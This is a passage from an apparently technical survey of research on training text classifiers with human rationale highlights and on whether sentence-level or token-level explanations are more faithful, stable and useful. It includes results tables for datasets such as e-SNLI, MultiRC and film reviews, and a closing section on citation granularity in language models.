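The network first learns to classify sentences, with most unmarked sentences left out to balance the classes. It then learns to predict the document labels.

Four of the five datasets contain articles about clinical trials, and the task is to judge a risk of bias, such as whether the trial assigned patients to treatments at random. These articles have about 300 sentences each and, on average, less than one marked sentence. The fifth dataset contains film reviews with 33 sentences, eight of them marked. Annotators had marked shorter snippets in the reviews, and the researchers extended these to full sentences.

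| Task | Equal weights | Weights learned from labels alone | Weights learned from marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 72.6% | 74.1% | 77.4% |
| Concealed assignment | 72.9% | 73.7% | 76.1% |
| Blinding of participants and staff | 74.2% | 74.3% | 76.5% |
| Blinding of outcome assessors | 63.6% | 63.3% | 69.7% |
| Film reviews | 87.1% | 86.7% | 90.4% |

Weighting sentences without using the marks (middle column) changed accuracy by −0.5 to +1.5 points, and adding the marks raised it by another 2.2 to 6.3. The networks trained with the marks beat the best linear models, some of which also used the marks, by only 0.1 to 2.2 points. These networks also predate pretrained encoders such as BERT, which have already learned far more about language before training on the task and may gain less from the marks.

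Zhang and colleagues (2016) present the highest-scoring sentences as the ones the model relied on most. Each of these sentences has a large weight, but many unmarked sentences can together outweigh them. For example, 299 unmarked sentences with a weight of 0.05 each have a total weight of about 15, compared with 0.9 for one clear piece of evidence.

### Why marked tokens are not equally useful

*What to Learn, and How* (Carton, Kanoria and Tan, 2021) reports that later attempts to raise accuracy with human highlights mostly failed, and examines the highlights to find out why. They do contain useful information, since on the reading-comprehension dataset MultiRC, an ordinary BERT model was 68% accurate when given full texts and 74% when given only the highlighted passages.

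The researchers then introduced errors into the marks. The advantage over full texts lasted until they had removed about 40% of the marked tokens. Adding the same number of irrelevant tokens did much less harm. Leaving out evidence is therefore worse than including irrelevant tokens, but the standard loss treats both errors alike. An average MultiRC text has 336 tokens, 52 of them marked, so a network that marks nothing classifies about 85% of the tokens correctly but misses all the evidence.

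The marks also vary in quality between examples. For 26% of the texts, BERT gave the wrong answer when it read only the marked passages. On about a quarter of those, it would have answered correctly from the full text.

Carton and colleagues started from a supervised selector and tried four changes:

- **Heavier weights for marked tokens** make the network miss fewer of them.
- **Whole-sentence selection** averages the token scores in each sentence and keeps or drops the sentence as a unit.
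- **Importance tags** let the predictor read the full text, with each token tagged as important or unimportant.
- **Selective supervision** ignores the marks on a training example if the predictor can't find the right label from them.

| Dataset | BERT on full text | Supervised selector | Best version | Units in the best version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 68.1% | 67.0% | 71.2% | Sentences |
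| FEVER | 90.2% | 90.7% | 91.5% | Sentences |
| e-SNLI | 89.7% | 87.8% | 90.1% | Tokens |

All three best versions used importance tags, so they were full-text models. The gain on e-SNLI was not statistically significant. Each best version was one of 36 or 72 that the researchers trained, so the number of attempts may account for part of the gains.

A regression over all the versions estimated what each change contributed. Heavier weights for marked tokens added 1.7 points on MultiRC and 0.7 on FEVER. Whole-sentence selection added 1.5 points on MultiRC, where people had marked whole sentences, and made no clear difference on FEVER. Selective supervision lowered accuracy on e-SNLI by 3.2 points, possibly because it left the model too few marks to learn from.

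### Marks and unfamiliar data

Marks that bring only small gains on familiar data could still be useful if they made a model more reliable on other data. Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) tested this in *ER-TEST* with BigBird, an encoder for long texts. They trained it on the film-review sentences of SST and on e-SNLI, the familiar datasets in the table, and compared several ways to score tokens and to measure how far those scores were from the marks. The table gives accuracy for sentiment and macro-F1 for NLI, averaged over three runs.

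| Extra loss | SST | Amazon | Yelp | Full film reviews | e-SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 46.2 |
| Gradient scores, absolute distance | 94.1 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 | 78.8 | 52.4 |
| Gradient scores, order only | 94.4 | 89.5 | 88.0 | 84.5 | 79.1 | 55.3 |
| Attention weights, squared distance | 94.7 | 91.9 | 94.7 | 95.8 | 76.0 | 48.6 |

The marks hardly changed accuracy on SST but raised it by up to 6 points on full film reviews and up to 9 points on MNLI. The "order only" loss, which requires only that marked tokens score higher than unmarked ones, was the best loss for MNLI but the worst for unfamiliar reviews. A designer who can test only on familiar data could easily choose the wrong loss.

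Both large gains were measured against weak or unstable baselines. On full film reviews, the model without marks had a standard deviation of 6.8 points between runs, which is larger than the gain. On e-SNLI it scored only 76, although BERT reaches about 90% accuracy on the same data. The marks may have partly made up for poor training.

Joshi and colleagues also replaced the human marks with a list of sentiment words, marking every listed word wherever it occurred. Accuracy on unfamiliar reviews was 92.0% to 95.8%, about as good as with human marks. The word list did worse than human marks on examples that people had edited to reverse the label, so the model does seem to learn something from marks made for each example that it doesn't learn from a list.

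For a model that started with 1,000 labelled examples, half an hour of marking improved accuracy on unfamiliar data about as much as 24 hours of labelling new examples. At the rates the researchers measured, an annotator would mark about 49 examples in that half hour and label about 1,850 in the 24 hours. Forty-nine examples seem too few to teach a model that much about which words matter, so the extra loss might help for some other reason. The main experiments can't show whether it does, because they have no control with randomly chosen marks.

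### Attention regularisation on fourteen tasks

Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, tested attention regularisation more broadly, on 14 tasks made from six datasets. They used four models with 110 to 160 million parameters: the encoders BERT and ModernBERT, and the language models Pythia and GPT-Neo, which read from left to right. The extra loss compared the marks with the attention weights in the last layer. They trained each model three times per task, with and without this loss.

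| Model | Tasks with a higher average F1 | Tasks where the gain was consistent |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 6 of 14 | 5 |
| Pythia | 7 of 14 | 3 |
| ModernBERT | 8 of 14 | 2 |
| GPT-Neo | 6 of 14 | 0 |

Kamp and colleagues counted a gain as consistent if its 95% confidence interval lay entirely above zero. Highlights gave a consistent gain in 10 of 56 combinations of model and task, though intervals based on three runs are rough.

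BERT gained most at recognising arguments about topics missing from its training data. Its F1 score rose by 14%, from 69 to about 79, which closed most of the gap with its score on familiar topics. The same marks lowered the other three models' scores on this task by 3% to 7%. ModernBERT gained most on HateXplain, a collection of social media posts labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. Its score rose by 22%, from 50 to about 61, but remained below the 66 that BERT reached without marks.

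In eight of the tasks, the model must detect whether a sentence contains a certain kind of phrase or name, such as a person's name. The marked tokens are the phrase or name itself, so the marks are about as informative as possible. Yet scores on these tasks changed by at most 5% in either direction. High baselines explain the small changes for BERT but not for GPT-Neo, which scored only 35 on detecting adjective phrases without the marks and no better with them.

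The researchers had expected informative marks to help most. They measured informativeness with a score called sufficiency:

Sufficiency = p(correct label | full text) − p(correct label | marked tokens only)

A sufficiency value near zero or below means that the marked tokens alone are enough for the model. Across the six datasets, sufficiency did not reliably predict the benefit of training on marks. The correlation for BERT was in the expected direction (−0.49) but far from significant (p = 0.33), and for the other models it was weak or absent.

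For individual examples, the pattern was even reversed. The model tended to make more correct predictions on examples with high sufficiency scores, whose marks are the least informative. Kamp and colleagues conclude that the score measures how the surrounding text affects the prediction, not how useful the marks are. The pattern is partly arithmetic, because a score above 0.5 requires the model to give the correct label a probability above 0.5 on the full text, so its prediction is correct. Likewise, when there are two labels, a score below −0.5 guarantees a wrong prediction.

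### Random tokens in place of human marks

Herrewijnen and colleagues ran the missing control by training BERT and DeBERTa to attend to either human-marked tokens or random ones. For each training text, they chose as many random tokens as humans had marked, avoiding the marked ones where possible. The datasets covered film reviews, hate speech and stance detection (judging whether a text is for or against something). They compared several loss functions, tuned λ for each and averaged the results of three runs.

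The following macro-F1 scores are for BERT on film reviews, averaged here over the five loss functions that used marks:

| Training examples | No extra loss | Human marks | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 57 | 62 | 55 |
| 200 | 48 | 66 | 64 |
| 500 | 74 | 89 | 87 |
| 1,472 | 92 | 93 | 91 |

With 200 or 500 training examples, marking random tokens produced nearly all of the gain that human marks did. The same happened on unfamiliar data. After training on 500 film reviews, BERT scored 53 on Yelp reviews without the extra loss, 76 with human marks and 74 with random tokens. Human marks kept a small lead in these averages, but results varied so much between loss functions that the lead may not mean much. With all 1,472 examples, neither kind of mark made much difference.

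The gains at 500 examples may also be inflated. BERT without the extra loss varied by 16 points between runs, and its tuning had selected the highest learning rate allowed.

Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that the extra loss acts as noise, which makes it harder for a model to memorise a small training set. To test this, they shuffled the labels so that memorising was the only way to learn them. Ordinary BERT began to memorise after about 100 training steps. BERT trained with the extra loss did not, whether the highlights came from people or were random. DeBERTa behaved the same way.

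Human marks did matter when the training data contained a strong misleading cue. The researchers took 500 film reviews and changed the punctuation in some of them, ending sentences with exclamation marks in positive reviews and question marks in negative ones. They then tested BERT on unmodified reviews. The averages below cover the same five loss functions:

| Training reviews with the cue | No extra loss | Human marks | Random tokens |
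|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 89 | 89 | 88 |
| 50% | 83 | 83 | 79 |
| 75% | 55 | 77 | 60 |

The random tokens never included the altered punctuation, so they too drew attention away from it. Human marks also drew attention towards words that express an opinion, which probably explains their advantage. But when the researchers reversed the cue by putting question marks in positive reviews, BERT trained at the 75% level scored about zero with or without marks. On the same test, DeBERTa scored 5 without the extra loss, 31 with random tokens and 45 with its best loss function for human marks. This loss function also lowered its score on unmodified reviews.

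### Token labels in argument mining

Token labels have worked better in argument mining, the task of finding arguments in text. In *Fine-Grained Argument Unit Recognition and Classification*, Trautmann, Daxenberger and colleagues (2019) built AURC-8, a dataset of 8,000 sentences on eight topics such as gun control and nuclear energy. Annotators marked any words that could complete the template "<TOPIC> should be supported/opposed, because …".

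A fixed rule turns these token labels into a sentence label. If no token belongs to an argument, the sentence is non-argumentative. Otherwise it is labeled as supporting or opposing the topic, whichever label is more frequent among its tokens. A model can therefore train on the token labels and apply the rule to its predictions, or train directly on the sentence labels.

Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2022) repeated the original comparison with BERT-large in *Perturbations and Subpopulations for Testing Robustness in Token-Based Argument Unit Recognition*. On familiar topics, training on token labels and training on sentence labels gave almost the same sentence-level F1 score (70.8 and 71.3). On new topics, token labels gave a higher score, 60.4, against 56.6 for sentence labels. This advantage is uncertain because the original experiment did not find it for the same pair of models (59.8 and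 60.2).

They then edited sentences on the new topics in three ways and asked only whether each contained an argument:

- They kept a phrase that announces an argument, such as "politicians think that", but followed it with something that isn't one.
- They added a non-argumentative sentence after an argument.
- They removed the non-argumentative words around an argument.

Each cell gives accuracy before and after the edit. The middle column shows results for a version with an extra layer that accounts for neighbouring labels.

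| Edit | Token labels | Token labels, extra layer | Sentence labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| False announcement | 87.5 → 83.2 | 87.8 → 85.6 | 83.5 → 80.8 |
| Added sentence | 76.0 → 83.0 | 79.0 → 76.0 | 63.8 → 64.0 |
| Removed context | 76.0 → 68.3 | 74.0 → 67.2 | 65.2 → 57.6 |

Kamp and colleagues (2022) conclude that token-trained models are generally more robust. The size of the accuracy drops only weakly supports this. The plain token model lost more accuracy than the sentence model after false announcements and about the same amount when context was removed. But both token models were more accurate than the sentence model in every condition, by 2 to 19 points.

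Some of that lead could come from a tendency to answer "argument", since the rule gives that answer whenever at least one token is argumentative. "Argument" is correct for every example except the false announcements, and on those the token models led by only 2 to 5 points. Three further tests, including one on whether errors depend on the share of argumentative words in a sentence, found no difference between the two kinds of training.

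### When fine labels help

In AURC-8, a token label means the same thing as a sentence label, namely that the labelled text gives a reason for or against the topic. Only 69.9% of the tokens in argumentative sentences belong to an argument, so a sentence label wrongly covers the rest, an error that token labels remove. In NLI, a highlighted word such as "sleeping" matters to the contradiction but doesn't contradict anything by itself, so the highlight leaves out most of the inference.

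How people made the labels also matters. AURC-8's annotators marked tokens first, and the sentence labels followed from their marks. The e-SNLI workers knew the label when they highlighted words, and their instructions differed by label. When Carton and colleagues trained BERT on the highlighted words as well as full texts, it scored nearly 100% when given only the highlights, probably because the choice of words revealed the label. Learning to predict such highlights may therefore help little on other data.

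Strict marking can also leave out useful words. Each HateXplain post has several annotators. Kamp and colleagues (2025) compared training on tokens that any annotator had marked with training on only those that all had marked. Training on any annotator's tokens worked as well or better for all four models. This fits Carton and colleagues' finding that leaving out evidence does more harm than including extra words.

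Finally, the methods differ in whether the label depends only on the token judgments. In the argument models it does, so a model can't learn the sentence label without learning to find the argument. With attention regularisation, a model can match the highlights and still base its label on something else. But relying on token judgments alone helps only if the token labels contain everything the final label needs. Popovič and Färber's token classifier learned only from highlights, and it may have done so badly on HANS because the highlights left out some of that information.

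## Whether finer explanations are more faithful, stable and useful

When a fixed rule turns judgments on units into a label, a reader can apply the rule by hand. The judgments are harder to check. A reader can draw different conclusions from a judgment depending on how much of the text the model could use when it judged that unit.

### What the model can read when it judges a unit

SLR-NLI and FGLR hide the other units when they judge a unit, so changing the others can't affect that judgment. A reader can therefore sometimes predict how the model would respond to a different text.

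In the Ottawa Sun example, FactAI wrongly labelled the fact about Postmedia's 2015 purchase a contradiction. If the premise dated the earlier sale to 1998, the hypothesis of a sale in the late nineties would be true. FactAI would still label the Postmedia fact a contradiction, because it processes that fact without the others, and the rule would return the wrong label. FGLR labelled the Postmedia fact neutral, so its answer would depend on how it labelled the fact about the 1998 sale.

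This reasoning assumes that the language model would word the Postmedia fact the same way. It generates the facts from the whole premise, so a change in one sentence could affect the wording of a fact drawn from another. FGLR's guarantee therefore applies only after the facts have been listed.

In JEDI and the token classifier SYRP-FT, the encoder processes the whole text before the model classifies any span or token. Popovič and Färber call JEDI's predictions faithfully interpretable, meaning that a reader can trace each one to a specific span. This is true for contradiction and entailment, because the final rule requires a matching span.

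But the reader can't conclude that the words in the span caused the label. The encoder could compute the answer from other parts of the text and attach it to that span. Training on highlights trains the model to select spans that an annotator would mark. This makes the spans plausible but doesn't limit what their scores depend on. The claim also fails for many neutral labels, which JEDI's global step assigns before it extracts any span.

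| | SLR-NLI and FGLR | JEDI | SYRP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a change to other units alter a unit's judgment? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Do the unit judgments alone determine the label? | Yes | No, the global step also counts | Yes |
| Does every contradiction label come with a unit judged contradictory? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An experimenter could measure how much the difference matters by editing words outside a span and counting how often the judgment of that span changes. Some changes would be desirable. In the HANS example, the judgment of "the artist slept" should depend on the "If" before it.

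Neither design explains why the model judged a unit as it did, and Stacey and colleagues (2022) warn that shallow cues may still influence their model's span judgments. Hiding the rest of the hypothesis may remove cues such as its length or the share of its words found in the premise, but it doesn't remove cues in single words. A model that associates "sleeping" with contradiction could label the span "is sleeping" a contradiction regardless of the premise.

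Small units can at least expose such habits, which could stay hidden in a whole-text classifier. Stacey and colleagues (2022) found that SLR-NLI sometimes labelled "a man" a contradiction when the premise mentioned a girl and "another person". In another case, it accepted "a man" for a tattooed basketball player whose gender the premise didn't state.

### How often the unit judgments are right

Stacey and colleagues (2022) checked SLR-NLI's spans using the words people had highlighted in the e-SNLI test set. As in training, they used only unbroken highlights and the spans that contained the full highlight. They compared the model's prediction for each of these spans with the label of the whole example.

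| Version of SLR-NLI | Label accuracy | Span judgments that match |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on labels alone | 90.3% | 84.8% |
| Longer, joined spans hidden in 10% of training examples | 90.3% | 87.9% |
| Trained on labels and highlights | 90.5% | 88.3% |

These results are good for a model whose first two versions were trained without span labels. Hiding the joined spans improved the match by about 3 points but didn't improve label accuracy, so label accuracy alone couldn't show that the explanations had room to improve.

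The test covers only the spans that contain the highlight. In the surfboard example, three of the nine spans contain "surfboard", the short one and two joined ones. If the model also wrongly judged "a man" to be neutral, the score would not change, and neither would the label, since the hypothesis is neutral anyway. An explanation could therefore include a wrong span in addition to the right one, and neither measure would count it as an error.

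Stacey and colleagues (2023) checked facts more completely, comparing FGLR and FactAI with human annotations of every generated fact in 100 validation examples. From ten training runs, they chose two in which both systems labelled these 100 examples equally well, and left out the hypothesis-conditioned facts. Precision is the share of a system's judgments of one kind that were right, and recall is the share of facts of that kind that it found.

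| True relation of the fact to the hypothesis | FGLR: precision / recall / F1 | FactAI: precision / recall / F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.24 / 0.76 / 0.36 | 0.44 / 0.68 / 0.53 |
| Neutral | 0.98 / 0.85 / 0.91 | 0.97 / 0.91 / 0.94 |
| Contradiction | 0.68 / 0.77 / 0.72 | 0.55 / 0.76 / 0.64 |
| Average F1 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

FGLR is more accurate than FactAI on whole examples but was slightly worse at classifying single facts. When it labelled a fact as entailing the hypothesis, the label was correct only about a quarter of the time. Its contradiction labels were more reliable than FactAI's, at 68% against 55%.

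Part of the low precision comes from the rarity of entailing facts. The table implies that nearly nine in ten facts were neutral and only about one in twenty entailed its hypothesis. FGLR wrongly predicted some relation for 15% of the neutral facts, and these errors outnumber the real entailments.

With four or five facts per example, a 15% error rate on neutral facts would make many labels wrong if the errors were random. Yet FGLR matched FactAI on labels, with an error rate of 9%. A likely reason is that many of FGLR's errors didn't change the label. When an entailed hypothesis needs two facts together, FGLR tends to accept one of them as enough. The annotators counted that judgment as wrong, but the label is still correct.

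FactAI's false contradiction about Postmedia was harmless in the same way, because the 1988 sale had already fixed the correct label.

The fact-level comparison is small, and the choice of runs affects it. FGLR usually labels more examples correctly than FactAI, even without hypothesis-conditioned facts, so in runs where they tie, FGLR may be weaker than usual or FactAI stronger. But the tie also means that differences in label accuracy can't explain the differences between their fact judgments.

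### Removing or keeping the rationale

For a model without such a rule, researchers often test faithfulness by changing the input. The *ERASER* benchmark made two measures popular. For a text x, a rationale r and the label ŷ that the model predicts from the full text, they are

Comprehensiveness = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without r)

Sufficiency = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | r alone)

Comprehensiveness measures how much the model's probability for ŷ drops when the rationale is removed. High values are good because a large drop suggests that the model needed the rationale. Sufficiency is the score that Kamp and colleagues (2025) calculated for human marks, but here it uses the predicted label instead of the correct one. Low sufficiency values are good.

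Comprehensiveness and sufficiency both depend on the size of the unit. A simple classifier might give each word a score for the label "negative", add up the scores and apply the sigmoid function σ to the total. If the scores in a review total 3, the probability of "negative" is σ(3) = 0.95. If the words in a rationale total w, comprehensiveness is σ(3) − σ(3 − w) and sufficiency is σ(3) − σ(w).

| Rationale | Total score w | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
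|---|---|---|---|
| The highest-scoring word | 1.0 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| The ten-word sentence around it | 2.0 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| The ten highest-scoring words in the review | 2.8 | 0.40 | 0.01 |

One sentence beats one word on both measures because it contains more of the evidence. Ten freely chosen words beat a ten-word sentence because the choices included that sentence's words. The result therefore depends on whether an experimenter compares equal numbers of units, which favours sentences, or equal amounts of text, which favours tokens. But in a real encoder, words depend on their neighbours, so ten isolated words could lose much of their effect.

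How models compare can also depend on the amount of text used. In *Hierarchical Interpretation of Neural Text Classification*, Yan, Gui and He (2022) tested three models on film reviews, using the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. VMASK learns to mask out unimportant words. HAN has attention weights for words and sentences. Their own model, HINT, also groups sentences by topic. HAN and VMASK had similar comprehensiveness when at most 5% of the words were removed, but VMASK did better when more were removed. On sufficiency, VMASK did worst when few words were kept, and its gap to HAN shrank once more than 20% were kept.

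Sentences are too long for the smallest of these shares. In a review of ten equally long sentences, one sentence is 10% of the text. An experimenter can either skip the 1% and 5% steps for sentence rationales or rank words for every model, as Yan and colleagues did. Ranking words puts the models on the same scale but no longer tests the sentence as a unit.

Another weakness is that the edited text may be unlike the model's training data. A low probability could then result from the broken text rather than the missing evidence. Removing scattered tokens probably causes this problem more than removing sentences, since a review with one sentence missing still reads like a review. Training can reduce the problem. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to reconstruct texts with masked tokens, so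 masked positions are familiar input. SLR-NLI is similarly trained on hypotheses with most of their words hidden.

A unit-by-unit classifier automatically passes both tests if we score its label rather than a probability. The label remains contradiction if we keep only a fact that FGLR judged to be a contradiction, and it must change if we remove every such fact. Perfect results would confirm that the program applies its rule, but not that the fact really contradicts the hypothesis.

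### Agreement with the annotators' unit

The usual scores for agreement with human marks favour whichever unit the annotators used. Suppose people marked one 20-word sentence in a 100-word review. A token selector that picks five words from that sentence, and no others, gets an F1 score of 0.40 because it has found only a quarter of the marked words. A sentence selector that picks the right sentence scores 1. If people had marked only two words in that sentence, the sentence selector would score 0.18 for the same choice.

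More generally, if people marked a tokens and the model selects s, the highest possible score is

Best F1 = 2 × min(a, s) / (a + s)

The score can reach 1 only if both selections have the same size.

Guerreiro and Martins compared selectors with human marks on beer and hotel reviews. The people who marked these reviews had marked whole sentences, so the researchers did not expect scattered tokens to agree well. They restricted three sampling-based selectors either to the highest-scoring tokens or to one continuous block of the same length:

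| Selector | Beer: scattered tokens → one block | Hotel: scattered tokens → one block |
|---|---|---|
| Original sampling method | 0.19 → 0.35 | 0.16 → 0.14 |
| Sampling with less variable training | 0.17 → 0.41 | 0.14 → 0.15 |
| Gumbel-Softmax | 0.27 → 0.42 | 0.36 → 0.36 |

On beer reviews, changing only the shape of the selection raised agreement by 0.15 to 0.24, but prediction errors grew slightly for the first two selectors and by more than half for the third. An explanation can therefore agree much more closely with human selections while the model predicts less well from it. On hotel reviews, blocks made almost no difference. A block helps only if it falls in the right place, and the low scores suggest that many did not.

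Yan and colleagues found a larger gap on beer reviews. They took the top 15% of words from VMASK and one sentence from HAN, and compared both with sentences people had marked as describing a beer's look, smell or palate. People had marked 16% to 34% of the text VMASK selected and 56% to 76% of the text HAN selected. Yan and colleagues attribute VMASK's poor result to the fact that it can select only tokens. This can explain why VMASK missed much of the marked text, but not why most of the words it selected were unmarked, since they could all have come from the marked sentences. VMASK may have picked words about other qualities of the beer, which is less likely when selecting a single sentence.

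F1 has a second problem, which Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, point out: it rises with the share of tokens selected. If people and a model each mark half the tokens at random, F1 is about 0.5, but if each marks a tenth, it is about 0.1. They use Cohen's kappa instead,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

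where pₒ is the share of tokens on which the two agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Random marking scores 0 on average, whatever its length.

Kappa corrects for chance, but an explanation still has an advantage if it uses the same unit as the annotation. Selecting five words from a marked 20-word sentence gives pₒ = 0.85 and pₑ = 0.77, so κ is only 0.35, while selecting the whole sentence gives κ = 1.

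People also disagree about small units. Brandl and Eberle had three annotators mark the words in Wikipedia extracts that supported or refuted claims about climate change, and the average kappa between pairs of annotators was 0.36. On short English film reviews, the words that four language models gave as their reasons mostly scored 0.4 to 0.6 when compared with human marks. The tasks differ, but given the first figure, a model could be expected to reach only low agreement with people on some texts.

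### Stability across models and runs

An explanation would be hard to trust if it changed whenever someone retrained the model or ran the explanation method again. *More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) compared the stability of sentence and token explanations in both cases. The explanations were attribution scores that a separate method computes after an ordinary classifier has made its prediction. The results therefore don't directly apply to classifiers such as SLR-NLI, whose explanations are part of the prediction.

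Their main method, SHAP, removes different combinations of units from a text and uses the model's responses to estimate how much each unit contributes. The units are either tokens, meaning words and word fragments, or whole sentences. The researchers tested BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each on film reviews, medical abstracts and Wikipedia articles, which the models had to classify as promotional or neutral.

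They compared the top quarter of the units in two rankings by dividing the number of units in both by the number in either. The comparison covered three situations:

- They trained the same model twice from different random starting values. Similar models should have similar explanations.
- They took a trained model and randomised all its layers outside the encoder. Explanations of this model should differ from those of the original.
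- They ran SHAP ten times on the same model and text. The explanations should agree.

The table gives the median difference in overlap between sentences and tokens, in percentage points. Each cell covers the four models.

| Data | Retrained model (positive favours sentences) | Partly randomised model (negative favours sentences) | Repeated runs (positive favours sentences) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | +5 to +22 | −17 to +14 | +62 to +67 |
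| Medical abstracts | +9 to +17 | −17 to +2 | +25 to +65 |
| Wikipedia articles | −25 to −4 | −23 to −6, and −44 for the smaller BERT | +12 to +36 |

Sentences were more stable than tokens in 8 of 12 comparisons between retrained models, but tokens were more stable for all four models on Wikipedia. In the randomised test, the exception was RoBERTa on film reviews and on medical abstracts. With Integrated Gradients, which computes attributions from gradients, sentences were still mostly more stable after retraining but did worse than tokens in the randomised test.

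Some of the apparent advantage of sentence explanations comes from having fewer units to rank. For BERT on film reviews, the trained and partly randomised models had no top sentences in common in 49% of cases, and no top tokens in common in 8%. Zafar and colleagues interpret this as greater robustness for sentences. But if a review has eight sentences, the top quarter is only two, and two unrelated rankings would have no top sentences in common 54% of the time. If it has 200 tokens, the top quarter is 50, and two unrelated rankings would almost always share some of them. So a gap like this can arise even if sentence and token explanations are equally sensitive to the randomisation.

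The result for retrained models is more convincing. In 53% of film reviews, two trained BERT models had exactly the same top sentences. Unrelated rankings of eight sentences would match less than 4% of the time. The top tokens never matched exactly, though this means little because a match would require agreement on dozens of tokens at once. However, the median differences in the table also favour sentences.

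Sentence explanations are much more stable than token explanations across repeated runs, mainly because SHAP has fewer units to estimate. SHAP can't try every combination of units when there are many, so Zafar and colleagues let it sample 2,048 combinations plus two for each unit. Ten sentences have only 1,024 combinations, which is within that limit, but 200 tokens have about 10⁶⁰, so each run draws a different tiny sample. When the researchers instead calculated token scores and added them up within each sentence, the sentence explanations often varied more than the token explanations. A unit-by-unit classifier avoids this problem because a trained model produces the same output each time, though retraining it could change that output.

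### What readers do with the highlights

Zafar and colleagues also tested whether highlights help people. They asked crowd workers to label film reviews and Wikipedia articles, and randomly assigned them to texts with no highlights, highlighted tokens or highlighted sentences. The highlights covered about 10% of each text and came from attributions for BERT.

| Highlights | Film reviews: accuracy | Film reviews: time | Wikipedia: accuracy | Wikipedia: time |
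|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 2,111 s | 62% | 2,292 s |
| Tokens | 80% | 2,084 s | 61% | 3,134 s |
| Sentences | 84% | 2,104 s | 65% | 2,047 s |

Workers did better with sentences than with tokens on both datasets. On Wikipedia they were also about a third faster, although times varied widely between workers. Zafar and colleagues suggest that scattered tokens take more effort to read because they lack the surrounding context.

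The accuracy gains are less certain than the paper's conclusion implies. Because the researchers compared three conditions, they required a p-value below 0.017 for each pair. The difference between tokens and sentences missed that threshold on both datasets, with p-values of 0.03 on film reviews and 0.10 on Wikipedia. On film reviews, people also did best with no highlights. Zafar and colleagues suspect that highlights help only on harder tasks. That would fit the Wikipedia result, but testing it would require more than two datasets.

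On the Wikipedia articles, token attributions were more stable when the researchers retrained the model, but readers did better with sentences. The workers had to find the correct label, so the experiment measures how well highlights support that task, not whether people understood why BERT had chosen its label.

A smaller study by Yan and colleagues complicates the case for larger units, because adding sentences to an explanation evidently doesn't make it better by itself. Three evaluators with computer science degrees rated explanations of 100 texts from 1 to 5. When they rated how easily they could predict the label from the explanation, HAN's words and sentences scored 3.89, VMASK's words alone 4.13, and HINT's words, sentences and topics 4.37. However, the models also produced explanations of different quality, and agreement between the evaluators was modest (a kappa of 0.37). The evaluators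 also rated HINT highest for faithfulness, but readers can judge only whether an explanation seems consistent with the prediction, not whether it caused the prediction.

### Citations in generated answers

Recent work on language models has found a similar problem with citation size. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked four models with 8 to 120 billion parameters to answer questions about long documents and cite their evidence. They divided each document into numbered chunks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences. The models could always read the whole document, so only the size of the citable unit changed.

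Another language model scored the citations for relevance and for whether they supported the statement. The researchers compared statements that cited similar amounts of text. In all 16 combinations of model and amount of text, the best chunk size was larger than the smallest, and in 12 it was four or eight sentences. The best size raised the citation score by 2% to 97% over the smallest, with a median of 40%. The overall correctness of the answers changed by only −2.3% to +4.4%.

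They suggest this is because a sentence cut off from its neighbours may not make clear whom or what it describes, as in the Ottawa Sun example. The scoring probably also contributes, because it counts a chunk as relevant if any part of it is, which favours larger chunks. Wang and colleagues reply that the support score, which treats all the cited text as one piece, also peaked before the largest size in 15 of 16 cases. This is good evidence against very large chunks, but it doesn't show how much of the gain over single sentences comes from the lenient relevance score.

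Small chunks hurt larger models most only when statements cited certain amounts of text. When a statement cited 16 to 31 sentences, the best chunk size improved the score by 2% for the 8-billion-parameter model and by 97% for the largest model. Across all statements, however, the largest model gained the least, at 18%.

Wang and colleagues didn't measure how easily people could check the citations, but their data cast some doubt on the usual argument for single sentences, which is that they are easier to check. When models had to cite single sentences and used 8 to 15 of them, they cited about nine per statement on average, and only 30% to 39% of those were relevant.
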